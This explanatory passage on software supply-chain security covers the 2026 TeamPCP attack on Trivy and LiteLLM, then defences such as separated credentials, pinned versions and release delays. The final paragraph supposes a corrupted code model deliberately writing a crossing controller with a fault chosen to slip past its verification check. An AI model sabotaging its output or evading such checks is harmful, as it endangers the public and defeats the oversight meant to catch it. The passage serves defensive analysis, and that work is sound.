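- **19 March.** TeamPCP used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. It also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a companion tool, which runs Trivy during automated builds, to malicious code. Aqua Security contained the attack about three hours later.
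- **22 March.** The attackers, who had regained access, published two more malicious versions of Trivy.
- **24 March.** With publishing credentials stolen from LiteLLM's build system, they released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, at 10:39 and 10:52 UTC.

Sources disagree on how long the LiteLLM versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* implies about three hours. The best evidence is the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public package index that distributed and then blocked the versions. It puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. The first user report reached PyPI after 1 hour 19 minutes, so the shorter estimates would mean that PyPI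 blocked the versions before anyone reported them.

In August 2026, CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company, published a list of more than 2,500 potentially exposed organisations and reported 434,000 exposed pipelines, the automated processes that build and test software. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News (2026) that the second figure counts captured files and events, not separate pipelines. Another company, Hudson Rock, examined 433,909 stolen files and linked 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 company domains, according to InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026*. A match means a file probably came from an organisation's systems, but it doesn't show that anyone used the credentials in it.

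Most of this exposure did not come from LiteLLM. SOCRadar found that 2,085 of the 2,188 organisations it analysed in the data (95%) already appeared before 24 March. The earliest record dates from 19 March, minutes after the attackers published the malicious version of Trivy. Hudson Rock attributes the stolen data to computers that ran LiteLLM, but the dates fit the attack on Trivy much better. In the most serious confirmed case, attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account. The Hacker News reports that the EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, has high confidence that they got in through the Trivy compromise.

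A reliability diagram of LiteLLM would probably have left out the Trivy scanner, since the gateway works even if Trivy fails to run. But Trivy ran in the same environment as the publishing credentials, so an attacker who controlled it could publish anything under LiteLLM's name. Trend Micro notes that scanners need broad access to the systems they examine, which makes them especially dangerous when compromised. Adding a check can therefore reduce accidents while giving attackers another way in. To find the easiest target, an engineer has to list what each component can access as well as what the system needs it to do.

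The case partly fits Varian's weakest-link model, because every project that used Trivy depended on how thoroughly Aqua Security had replaced its credentials. But LiteLLM's developers could have protected themselves without Aqua Security's help. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, name three weaknesses in their own process: all the build steps shared one environment, the publishing credentials were long-lived and available to every step, and the build did not specify which version of Trivy to install.

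Correcting any one of those weaknesses would probably have stopped this attack on LiteLLM, but TeamPCP could then have moved on to the next-easiest target. SOCRadar links the group to attacks on several other software tools in 2026, including the command-line version of the password manager Bitwarden.

### Limiting what one component can reach

Many security engineers accept that attackers will take over some component sooner or later, and try to stop them from getting further. They give each component only the permissions it needs, keep credentials separate and place further defences behind the first. This turns a single point of failure into one member of a larger cut set, so the attacker has to compromise the other members too.

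Dholakia and Jaff are rebuilding LiteLLM's release process along these lines. Tests, security scans and publishing will each run in a separate environment, so a compromised scanner should no longer be able to read the publishing credentials. They are also replacing long-lived credentials with ones that expire quickly, and adding signatures so users can check where a release came from.

Two parts of the March attack support this approach. Aqua Security builds its commercial products on separate systems with separate credentials, and it found no sign that the attackers had reached them. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run package, was also unaffected because it specified exact versions of the software it needed. But FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM had version requirements that would have accepted the malicious versions.

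PyPI also recommends waiting a few days before installing new releases. A three-day delay would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM, since PyPI blocked them within hours. But a delay works only if someone else finds the problem during the wait, and it can hold back urgent security fixes. A delay would have given little protection against the redirected labels in the Trivy attack, because a request for a version several years old could return code written that week. Aqua Security therefore advises users to identify code by a cryptographic fingerprint, which changes whenever the code does.

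Layers of defence are weaker if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose an attack has a 0.1 probability of getting past each of three independent layers, so one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. An attacker who can make 1,000 attempts unnoticed has a 63% chance of success. Even an alarm that usually misses an attack can add a lot of protection. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of being noticed and getting the attacker permanently shut out, the overall chance of success is at most about 2%, however many attempts the attacker plans.

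Separation also fails if the parts share a credential or an administrator. Replacing only some of the credentials has a similar effect, as Aqua Security found after 1 March. Stolen credentials remain useful until someone cancels them. According to The Hacker News, the FBI warned in July that criminals would probably use those from this campaign long after the original attack.

Attackers may also take over the component that enforces the separation. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system accepts uploads only from a project's approved release process, so it would have blocked an upload that used only a stolen password or token. FutureSearch argues that it would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. But at Trivy, the attackers made the project's own release process publish the malicious version, which a system like this would not block.

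Some components need dangerous access to do their job. A gateway such as LiteLLM has to handle requests to AI models and the keys used to pay for them, so its operator can limit which keys it holds but can't remove them all. Similarly, the operator of an AI agent that must approve payments can cap each payment or require a person to approve large ones, but an attacker who controls the agent can still approve any payment within those limits.

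Restricting permissions also does not help when a component can do harm through its normal output. If an attacker corrupted the crossing company's code model, the model could write a controller that leaves the gates up when two trains arrive close together, without needing any passwords or network access. The company would install that controller unless a later check caught the fault. The attacker could choose a fault that the check was likely to miss, so the 99.9% detection coverage measured on the model's accidental errors might not apply.
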